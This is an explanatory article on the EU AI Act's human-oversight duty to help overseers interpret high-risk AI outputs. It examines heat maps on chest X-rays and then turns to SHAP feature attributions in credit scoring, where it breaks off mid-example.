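# Interpretation tools for high-risk AI outputs under Article 14(4)(c) of the EU AI Act

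## What Article 14(4)(c) requires

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and the Council and the European Parliament amended it in 2026. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes a law that regulates systems according to the risk they pose. The Act bans a few practices and sets requirements that high-risk systems must meet before anyone sells them or puts them to use in the EU. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU product law covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams or border control.

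The provider and the deployer share the duties. The provider is whoever develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its professional activity, such as a hospital, bank or employer. Article 14 requires human oversight while the system is in use, and the overseer is the person the deployer assigns to this task. The overseer is often the radiologist, loan officer or recruiter who has to accept the system's output or set it aside.

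The person overseeing a high-risk AI system often has little information for judging its outputs. On its public overview page, *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the law partly by the fact that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a prediction or took an action, which makes it hard to judge whether, for instance, a job applicant was treated unfairly. Article 14(4)(c) addresses this problem for the overseer and mentions interpretation tools, which the Act does not define. The term covers anything that gives the overseer information about an output beyond the output itself, such as a coloured overlay on an X-ray, numbers showing how much each fact about an applicant contributed to a credit score, a statement of what change would have reversed a refusal, an estimate of uncertainty, or a language model's written explanation of its output.

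### The wording of point (c)

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Point (c) is "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output, taking into account, for example ...". The other four are to understand the system's capacities and limitations (a), remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too readily (b), disregard or reverse an output (d), and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar (e).

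"Enabled" describes a person's condition, which is unusual in a technical requirement. An accurate manual that no loan officer can follow does not enable anyone, but a provider has done its part if any trained officer could read the output, even if one misreads a score. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls this a capability standard and doubts that a regulator can verify it any better than a client can. Inspectors see that a deployer assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy for ability. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and uses the claim as a premise for a mathematical model of contractual penalties, so it rests more on argument than on evidence from inspections. The claim seems right about paper audits but goes too far as a general one, because an investigator could give overseers a batch of outputs with known errors and count how many they catch.

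The meaning of "as appropriate and proportionate" depends on Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The phrase can reduce the duty or add to it. For example, a teacher who checks a proposed mark against the essay needs less help interpreting the output than a border officer who has a minute to decide about a flagged traveller.

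The Act does not define "correctly interpret" either. "Correctly" implies that a reader can get some fact about the output right or wrong, but the Act does not specify which fact. Article 13(1), the general transparency rule, uses the same verb in requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The phrase "use it appropriately" suggests a practical standard, under which an interpretation is good enough if a person who acts on it uses the output properly.

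The adopted text introduces interpretation tools with "for example", where the Commission's 2021 proposal had "in particular". The proposal also called for overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities, which the adopted text changed to "properly understand". Both changes loosen the duty, and the first weakens the claim that a provider must offer an interpretation tool.

The last word, "available", is ambiguous. If it refers to the tools that come with the system, a provider who builds none leaves the overseer with nothing to take into account, and the phrase has no effect. If it refers to the methods that exist in the field, the provider has to know what researchers and vendors offer for its kind of model and needs a reason for leaving it out. The second meaning fits better in a provision about how providers design and supply systems, but courts have not yet had to choose because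 the duty does not yet apply. On either meaning, a method can be available, and even popular, but still misleading.

### Whether the provider must supply an explanation

On an ordinary reading, Article 14(4)(c) does not require a provider to supply any particular tool. The legislators did specify a safeguard in Article 14(5), which lets a deployer act on a remote biometric identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Point (c) contains no comparable requirement. Article 14(3) also lets the provider choose between building measures into the system and identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. A plain output with a clear legend, together with training that the provider specifies, could therefore be enough, provided that overseers read the output correctly.

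Panigutti and colleagues came to a similar view in 2023, when the law was still a proposal. They concluded that it neither required explainability techniques nor prohibited opaque models. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, likewise lists the techniques among the practices that can help a provider comply with Article 13. A provider may also avoid the need for them by building an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reached its output. The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes afterwards for a model whose workings people cannot follow directly.

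On a more demanding reading, some systems cannot be overseen without an explanation of the individual case. This reading relies on Article 14(1), under which people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and on point (d), under which the overseer must be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation". Suppose a model combines several hundred variables about a person into one risk score. Its error rate over the past year is useful to know, but it is the same for every case, so it gives the overseer no reason to reject one score and accept another. The overseer can only accept every score or redo each assessment by hand, and neither is effective oversight of the system. On this reading, correctly interpreting such a system's output therefore requires information about the individual case, and the soft wording of point (c) cannot remove the requirement in paragraph 1. Proportionality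 then counts against the provider, because the most serious decisions require the most support.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which appeared in May 2026, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk group. Bauer reports that, under the same draft, a person who cannot in fact overturn the output makes no difference to the classification. For recruitment, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gives the draft's key consideration as the system's actual influence on the decision. The draft concerns which systems are high-risk, so it does not establish a duty to explain, but it suggests that the Commission will not be satisfied with an overseer who has only formal authority.

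How far the demanding reading applies depends on what else the overseer can see. A radiologist has the scan and a teacher has the essay, so each can form an opinion without the model. An overseer who has only the score, or a file too large to assess unaided, depends on what the provider supplies. Even then, the information need not be an explanation. An uncertainty estimate also varies from case to case and may show the overseer more directly which outputs to doubt.

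A harder objection is that the explanations themselves may be misleading or uninformative. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that algorithmic explanations often don't mean what a reader would intuitively expect, and that popular explanation algorithms are uninformative about the behaviour of complex models. The methods rely on strong assumptions about the model, and readers cannot tell from the explanation whether those assumptions hold. If this is right, a provider with a very complex model cannot satisfy the demanding reading by adding a standard tool. It would need a simpler model or separate evidence that the tool is valid for this one. Without either, it would have to keep the system out of uses where the overseer has nothing else to rely on.

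The literal reading is better on whether the Act prescribes a tool, since the Act plainly does not. But a provider must still enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, so it may not deliver a bare number to someone who cannot make sense of it. A provider who omits every tool has to be able to show that overseers can do so without one.

### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

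Part of the provider's duty is documentation. Article 13(3), which the European Commission's *Article 13* gives in full, sets the minimum content of the instructions for use, and three of its items concern interpretation. Where applicable, the provider must describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output (point (b)(iv)) and include information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately (point (b)(vii)). Point (d), which has no "where applicable" qualifier, covers the human oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical measures that make the outputs easier to interpret.

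A credit-scoring example shows the difference between the first two items. Suppose the system displays, next to each score, how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered it. Under (b)(iv) the provider states that the system has this display and how it produces the numbers. Under (b)(vii) the provider states how to read them. A careful provider would also explain how not to read them, for instance that a large number beside "income" does not mean a higher income would change the decision. A provider that describes the display but not how to read it has met only the first item. Article 13(2) also requires the instructions to be correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers, so a formula in an appendix would probably not be enough for staff in a branch office.

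Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which supplement a standard explanation with information about how robust and valid it is for the case at hand and a plain statement of what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. The cards are meant to move responsibility from the user, who currently has to know the method's pitfalls, to the provider, who can check for them. Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could put some of the Act's provisions into practice. The idea is an attractive way to meet (b)(vii), but a card is only as good as the mathematical guarantee behind it, and for some models there may be no useful guarantee.

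Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Judging by the copy of the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the 2026 amendments left that wording unchanged. According to the German engineering association VDE, the provider implements oversight technically and the deployer assigns it to people.

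The instructions for use link the provider's duties to the deployer's, because Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow them. If the provider states there that a score ranks applicants and does not give a probability of default, a bank that treats 0.2 as a one-in-five chance has departed from the instructions and is responsible for the misreading. If the provider omits the point, the failure is primarily its own. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must also inform the provider and the authority, and suspend use, when it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. A hospital that finds its staff repeatedly misreading the same display arguably has such a reason.

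The division of responsibility between provider and deployer is less clear where a tool is sound but difficult to use. Günther and colleagues note that it takes detailed expert knowledge to draw justified conclusions from the output of common explanation methods. A provider might answer a complaint about misreadings by pointing to Article 26(2) and saying that the deployer should have assigned someone who knew statistics. The deployer can reply that point (c) concerns the people who will actually do the job, and that the provider sold the system for use at a bank counter. The deployer's argument seems stronger wherever the provider knew who the users would be, since Article 14(3) ties the oversight measures to the context of use, among other things.

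### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 concerns the person about whom the deployer makes a decision, rather than the person who supervises the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone subject to a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse.

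The duty under Article 86 therefore falls on the deployer, arises after the decision, and covers the whole decision, including whatever the human contributed. It is also narrower in scope than Article 14(4)(c), because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient whose doctor used an AI-based medical device would generally have to look to other law. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide the right. A legal opinion from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that the equivalent right in the EU's data protection regulation will overshadow it and limit its practical impact. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants more from Article 86, namely explanations that let people effectively challenge a decision.

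A provider does not meet Article 14 simply by designing its explanations for Article 86. A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what to do differently or whether there are grounds for complaint, while the loan officer wants to know whether to trust the score. A statement that a larger account balance would have led to approval may help the applicant without helping the officer judge whether the model has made a mistake.

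### When the duties apply, and what guidance exists

The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the postponement to late harmonised standards, most of which are still in development, and to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

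A system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must be made to comply regardless. If a bank bought a credit model in 2026 and left it unchanged, the model could run for years without anyone being required to enable its overseers to interpret its output correctly, as point (c) describes.

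Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the sections that the legislators postponed. Before the amendment, the Austrian Sozialministerium (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. If that date still holds, people may have a right to explanations before providers have to supply deployers with the material for them. But the right may have no effect for now, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was postponed too.

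By early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have published guidelines on Article 14, which leaves providers to work out for themselves what counts as a correct interpretation under point (c). Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and Better Regulation's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* gives the article's 2024 wording. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records that the Commission planned them for 2026. The European Commission (2026) first issued draft guidelines on classification, in which it announced that guidelines on the high-risk requirements would follow and noted that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines it published on 12 November 2026 cover the labelling and disclosure duties of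 Article 50, as Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes.

### Three things an overseer may need to read correctly

Suppose a system marks school essays and gives one of them 42 out of 100. The teacher who oversees it might ask what the 42 means. It could be the mark a human examiner would probably give, the share of marking criteria the essay meets, or the essay's rank among a hundred others. A teacher who mistakes a rank for a mark misinterprets the output even if the system works perfectly. A legend and a sentence in the instructions can make the meaning clear without an algorithm.

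The teacher may also want to know which features of the essay brought the mark down to 42. Heat maps, feature attributions (numbers that divide an output among the input facts), counterfactual explanations (statements of a small change that would have altered the output) and written reasons are all offered as ways to show this. Third, the teacher may want to know how likely the 42 is to be wrong, meaning how often the system's mark for essays like this one differs by more than five points from the examiners'. Accuracy figures show this for essays in general, and uncertainty estimates are meant to show it for the single essay.

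Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. People use weather forecasts sensibly because they know what "70% chance of rain" means and how often such forecasts come true, though few could say how the forecaster's model arrived at the figure. Conversely, a teacher can know exactly why the model gave 42 and still not know whether 42 is fair. The likelihood of error matters most when deciding whether to override an output. The reasons for the output help indirectly, when the overseer recognises one of them as bad. This requires an overseer who knows the subject and an explanation that accurately describes the model.

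An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce the output, and plausible if it looks convincing to its reader. Suppose the marking system relies almost entirely on length, and gave 42 because the essay is short. An explanation that highlights two weakly argued sentences is plausible, since a teacher would mark those sentences down too, but it is unfaithful. The explanation "180 words" is faithful. It would strike the teacher as absurd, which is useful because it shows that nobody should use the model for marking.

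Plausible but unfaithful explanations could worsen automation bias, which point (b) addresses. Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or over-rely, on a system's output, where over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that one should have rejected. Automation bias occurs even without explanations. In a crossover study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, which Bauer cites, it accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The highlighted sentences might increase it by giving the teacher a reason to agree with a mark that the model reached on other grounds. They look the same on the screen whether or not the model used them, so someone has to test the model to find out, for example by padding the essay with empty sentences and checking whether the mark goes up.

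## Heat maps on chest X-rays

Several companies sell software that analyses a chest X-ray, suggests a finding such as pneumonia, and colours the part of the image said to account for the suggestion. The overlay is a heat map, which researchers also call a saliency map. It is meant to help the overseer, the doctor who reads the X-ray, decide whether to accept the suggestion.

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if one of the product laws in Annex I covers it and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, is one of those laws, and its Rule 11 puts software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. For devices in these classes, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must check the manufacturer's work. Software that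 marks a suspected finding for a doctor is therefore normally high-risk. A program that only stores and sends images is not high-risk, because it is not a medical device. The manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### How software computes a heat map

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each finding it covers. Each score depends on all the pixels at once, through millions of learned numbers called weights, so nobody can tell the reason for a score by looking at the weights.

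The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if someone altered each pixel very slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where x is the image and S the score. The result is one number per pixel, and the software gives the strongest colours to the largest numbers.

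A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a toy model with two pixels computes its score as 3 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, whatever the image. If the first pixel is nearly black (0.1) and the second is bright (0.9), they add 0.3 and 0.45 to the score. The map colours the first pixel more strongly, even though the second contributed more.

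Maps of single pixels can also fail to distinguish one class from another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show that existing methods produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph of both animals. Their alternative, Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM), starts from a later stage of the network. A convolutional network, a common type for X-rays, detects patterns in the image through a series of layers. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears and how strongly. The chest X-ray model that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues built for *Fool Me Once?* (2024) has 1,024 such grids of 7 by 7 cells.

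Grad-CAM first works out how much each grid matters for the finding in question. It takes the gradient of the finding's score with respect to every cell of the grid and averages the results:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $y^c$ is the raw score for finding c, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value in row i and column j of grid k, and Z is the number of cells. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is positive if more of pattern k would raise the score and negative if it would lower it. The method then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets every negative cell to zero:

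$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, the software stretches the small grid over the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose there were only two grids, each 2 by 2 cells. Grid 1 has 0 and 4 in its top row, 0 and 1 in its bottom row, and a weight of 0.5. Grid 2 has 3 and 0 in its top row, 1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum has −0.6 and 2 in its top row and −0.2 and 0.5 in its bottom row. Setting the negative cells to zero leaves the top right corner bright, the bottom right faint, and the left side blank.

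### How to read a coloured region

A red patch over the lower left lung next to the word "pneumonia" means only that the pneumonia score for this image responded most to patterns the network detected in roughly that area. The pattern may be the cloudy shadow of an infection, the edge of the heart, a tube, or a letter that the radiographer placed on the film. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their photographs. Their map easily finds the cat, but its resolution is too low to show why the network classified the animal as a tiger cat in particular.

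The colour does not show whether the suggestion is right either. Even when a model wrongly reports pneumonia, its score still responded most to some region of the image. Software commonly scales the colours separately for each image, so the strongest cell is always red, and a map for a score of 3 per cent can look the same as one for 97 per cent. A provider that scales its maps this way should say so in the instructions, because a doctor could easily mistake a deeper red for greater certainty.

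Blank areas are just as easy to misread. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which hides any evidence against the finding. A map for pneumonia also does not show whether there is a broken rib or a nodule elsewhere in the image, so an uncoloured area is not necessarily healthy. The borders are imprecise too. On a chest film 35 centimetres wide, one cell is 2.5 centimetres wide in a 14 by 14 grid and 5 centimetres wide in a 7 by 7 grid, so a small nodule can occupy a fraction of a cell.

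### Testing whether the map depends on the model

All of this assumes that the map reflects the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the map changed. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they cannot explain how the trained network connects images with answers. Adebayo and colleagues compare this with assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and getting the same explanations as before.

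Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, did not change. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get a sharper picture. Both produced output resembling that of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in any image without a model or training data. On an X-ray, such a method would presumably trace ribs and heart borders neatly, and a doctor could mistake the neat outlines for careful analysis.

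Looking at the maps is an unreliable way to spot the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. After they randomised several blocks of the network, the map still showed the shape of a bird, but its ranking of pixels from evidence for the prediction to evidence against it no longer correlated with the original ranking.

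These experiments used photographs, pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and the choice of images affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) 

showed that the randomisation tests give different verdicts on different tasks. If a picture contains a single object, a map that responds to the content of the picture will mark that object whether or not the network has learned anything. When the test images held several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and its maps differed from those of an untrained network. It passed, and so did the plain gradient.

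Chest X-rays are closer to the single-object case, since the lungs and heart sit in much the same place in every film. A method that tends to colour the lower lungs would look sensible for many cases of pneumonia, whatever the model had learned. Grad-CAM's good result on photographs is therefore weak evidence about a particular medical product. A provider can repeat the tests on its own model and images with little effort. Passing them is only a minimum, because a map can change when the model changes and still mark the wrong region.

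### Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline

A heat map on a chest X-ray can be checked against a radiologist's outline of the disease, a comparison that essays and loan applications do not allow. The public dataset CheXlocalize consists of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Its test set has 668 images from 500 patients, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's hottest point falls inside the outline.

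In the comparison that introduced the dataset in 2022, seven heat-map methods all did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but its hit rate was still about 29 per cent below theirs. It did worst on small findings and on those with complicated shapes. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, applied Grad-CAM to a different network and found a larger gap, with an average hit rate of 0.376 against 0.814 for a radiologist. The averages conceal large differences between findings:

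| Finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.195 | 1.000 |

The figure for pneumothorax is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.5. Even so, the table suggests that a doctor could reasonably use the hottest point to look for consolidation but should not use it to look for a nodule. Grad-CAM located disease much better on one study's network than on the other's, so a provider cannot rely on published figures and has to test the method on its own product.

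A high hit rate would still not show that the map is faithful to the model. Wienholt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R and every X-ray without one carries the letter L. A network trained on it learns to classify the X-rays by letter. One explanation method marks the letter each time, while another marks bones at random and sometimes hits the fracture. The random method scores higher against radiologists' outlines, although its marks have nothing to do with how the network decides. A radiologist would probably prefer it too, because radiologists look for fractures in bones.

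Networks do take such shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia model sometimes relied on the markers that show the patient's left and right sides, and DeGrave and colleagues, who found the same in COVID-19 models. Agreement with a radiologist's outline therefore measures localisation, and also plausibility, since a map that marks the diseased area will convince a doctor. When the map and the outline disagree, the map may accurately show a shortcut, or it may misrepresent a model that used the right area. They may also differ without either being wrong. For example, radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while the model may need only its edges.

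Testing a heat map's faithfulness requires changing the image. If covering the red area with a neutral patch leaves the pneumonia score unchanged, the map was wrong about which area affected the score. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps look very similar to maps made by systematically covering parts of a photograph, and require a small fraction of the computation. The covering test can also mislead, because a grey square on a lung is unlike anything in the model's training data and may change the score for that reason alone.

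### What doctors did with the explanations

In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* the main trial of whether such explanations protect doctors from a faulty model. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed real patients with respiratory failure, with and without help from a model, and half of them also received an explanation of the model's decision. The participants worked in 13 American states and each saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

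The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73 per cent without any model. The sound model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and by 4.4 points when its predictions came with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In principle, a doctor who saw colour on the bones in a case of suspected pneumonia had reason to reject the advice. But the doctor also had to tell whether the model relied on bone or the map was merely imprecise, since coarse maps often spill over the edge of the lung. This is a particular problem for Article 14 because it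 suggests that even a map that correctly exposes a fault may not help the overseer reject the output.

In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each reviewed eight chest X-rays with advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. Some saw the advice explained with boxes drawn around the relevant part of the X-ray, and others with a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, physicians with boxes reached the right diagnosis in 92.8 per cent of cases, against 85.3 per cent for those with examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

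The boxes also led physicians to accept the advice faster, whether it was correct or not. They did not notice this effect, since neither their confidence nor their ratings of the advice's usefulness differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The experiment has limited relevance to real heat maps because radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, and no model generated them. It also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

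Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students with some training in reading chest X-rays to assess 80 images each. Participants saw 20 images with the model's suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a short written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestion was right 70 per cent of the time. Written explanations alone caused significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation.

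Three radiologists had also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was clinically correct. The effect of the explanations on participants depended on these ratings. In one case the model wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanation helped participants notice the error. In another it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation misled them. When the model's suggestion was correct, a poor explanation did harm by making participants doubt it.

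So an explanation helps when it is better for correct suggestions than for wrong ones. This gives providers a reason not to make their maps and text more clinically plausible without improving the model, because doing so removes the signs by which doctors recognise its mistakes. The 70 per cent accuracy was chosen for the experiment, and doctors who see fewer errors in practice might be less alert to them.

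The benefit for specialists looks small. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. Such ratings are little evidence of whether doctors read the maps correctly, since the physicians in the 2022 experiment did not notice how the boxes affected them.

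Written reasoning may affect specialists differently. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from the language model GPT-4, including its errors. Those who saw a step-by-step rationale did better than those who saw only a diagnosis or a list of five possible ones. This contrasts with the over-reliance that Kayser and colleagues found, though a radiologist can check each step against the image more easily than a medical student can.

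### Building the map into the model

Wienholt and colleagues' model, MedicalPatchNet, produces its heat map without a post-hoc step. It cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately with the same network, and averages the scores to get the result for the whole image. The heat map displays the score of each square, with red for evidence in favour of the finding and blue for evidence against it. No information passes between squares before the averaging, so any square that influences the result shows up in the map.

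The restriction barely reduced accuracy. Across the ten outlined findings, the model had an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.) The exception was pneumonia, on which the ordinary network did better. The average hit rate rose from 0.376 to 0.485, still far below the radiologist's 0.814.

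Wienholt and colleagues attribute the maps' greater faithfulness to the model's design, not to the higher hit rate. They also describe the design's limits. The model cannot combine signs from distant parts of the chest, such as an enlarged heart together with fluid in both lungs. If it has learned to recognise a particular scanner from the overall texture of the image, every square changes in a similar way and the map doesn't reveal the problem. The map also doesn't show which feature inside a square produced the score. Wienholt and colleagues describe the explanations as accessible to people without AI expertise, but their evaluation measured classification and localisation, so it is still unclear whether doctors would catch more errors with them.

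### Patients and models

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows a region, and the doctor has to guess what the model found there. People tend to assume the model's reason was the one they would have had themselves. The three recommend validating the model thoroughly, within and outside the hospital where it was developed, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

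The defence of heat maps rests largely on other uses. Selvaraju and colleagues used theirs to locate objects without training the network on locations, and to detect bias in a dataset. They also report that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by its explanations, even when both made the same predictions. That last result is less reassuring because the explanations came from Guided Grad-CAM, which later failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Wienholt and colleagues give a better example. In an X-ray that their models wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, two related methods and MedicalPatchNet all marked the chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the models had apparently learned to recognise the treatment.

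Ghassemi and her co-authors seem right that heat maps do little to help a doctor judge whether the suggestion for one patient is correct. The results of Jabbour and colleagues also suggest this. The chest tube example is a stronger argument for giving heat maps to the people who develop and audit a model, who can collect hundreds of wrong predictions and look for a pattern. A hospital could do this too if its staff recorded the cases in which the heat map highlighted something irrelevant.

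A heat map used only to locate a finding does not need to be faithful, meaning that it need not show what the model relied on. If a red spot draws a doctor's attention to a shadow behind the heart, the doctor can judge the shadow directly, whether or not the model used it. For this purpose the hit rate is the right measure, and the instructions for use should give it for each finding. A provider who presents the map as the reason for the score needs the randomisation and covering tests instead. A provider who mainly wants to show doctors where to look could also train the software on radiologists' outlines, so that it outputs the location directly, with an error rate that the provider can measure and disclose.

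## Feature attributions in credit scoring

A bank's scoring model estimates that an applicant for a consumer loan has a 50 per cent risk of default. Beside this figure, the loan officer sees a feature attribution, a chart with a bar for each fact about the applicant. The bar for late payments shows +25 and the bar for high debt shows +20. Facts that lowered the estimated risk would have bars pointing the other way. The chart is meant to help the loan officer decide whether to follow the score.

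A loan officer has nothing like an X-ray to check a credit score against, so a misleading feature attribution chart can do more damage at a bank than a misleading heat map does in a hospital. Many feature attribution charts come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It is now one of the most widely used post-hoc explanation methods.

### How SHAP divides a score

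SHAP uses a calculation from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its players according to what each of them adds. What a player adds can depend on who is already in the team, so Shapley considered every order in which the players could join. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, taken over all these orders.

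In a credit model, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the standard formula for the share of fact j:

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

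N is the set of all n facts, and S is any group of them that excludes j. v(S) is the model's score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the other facts have baseline values. The bracket is the change in the score from adding j to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before j.

Suppose the model uses only two facts and gives these risks:

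| Late payments | High debt | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | 15% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

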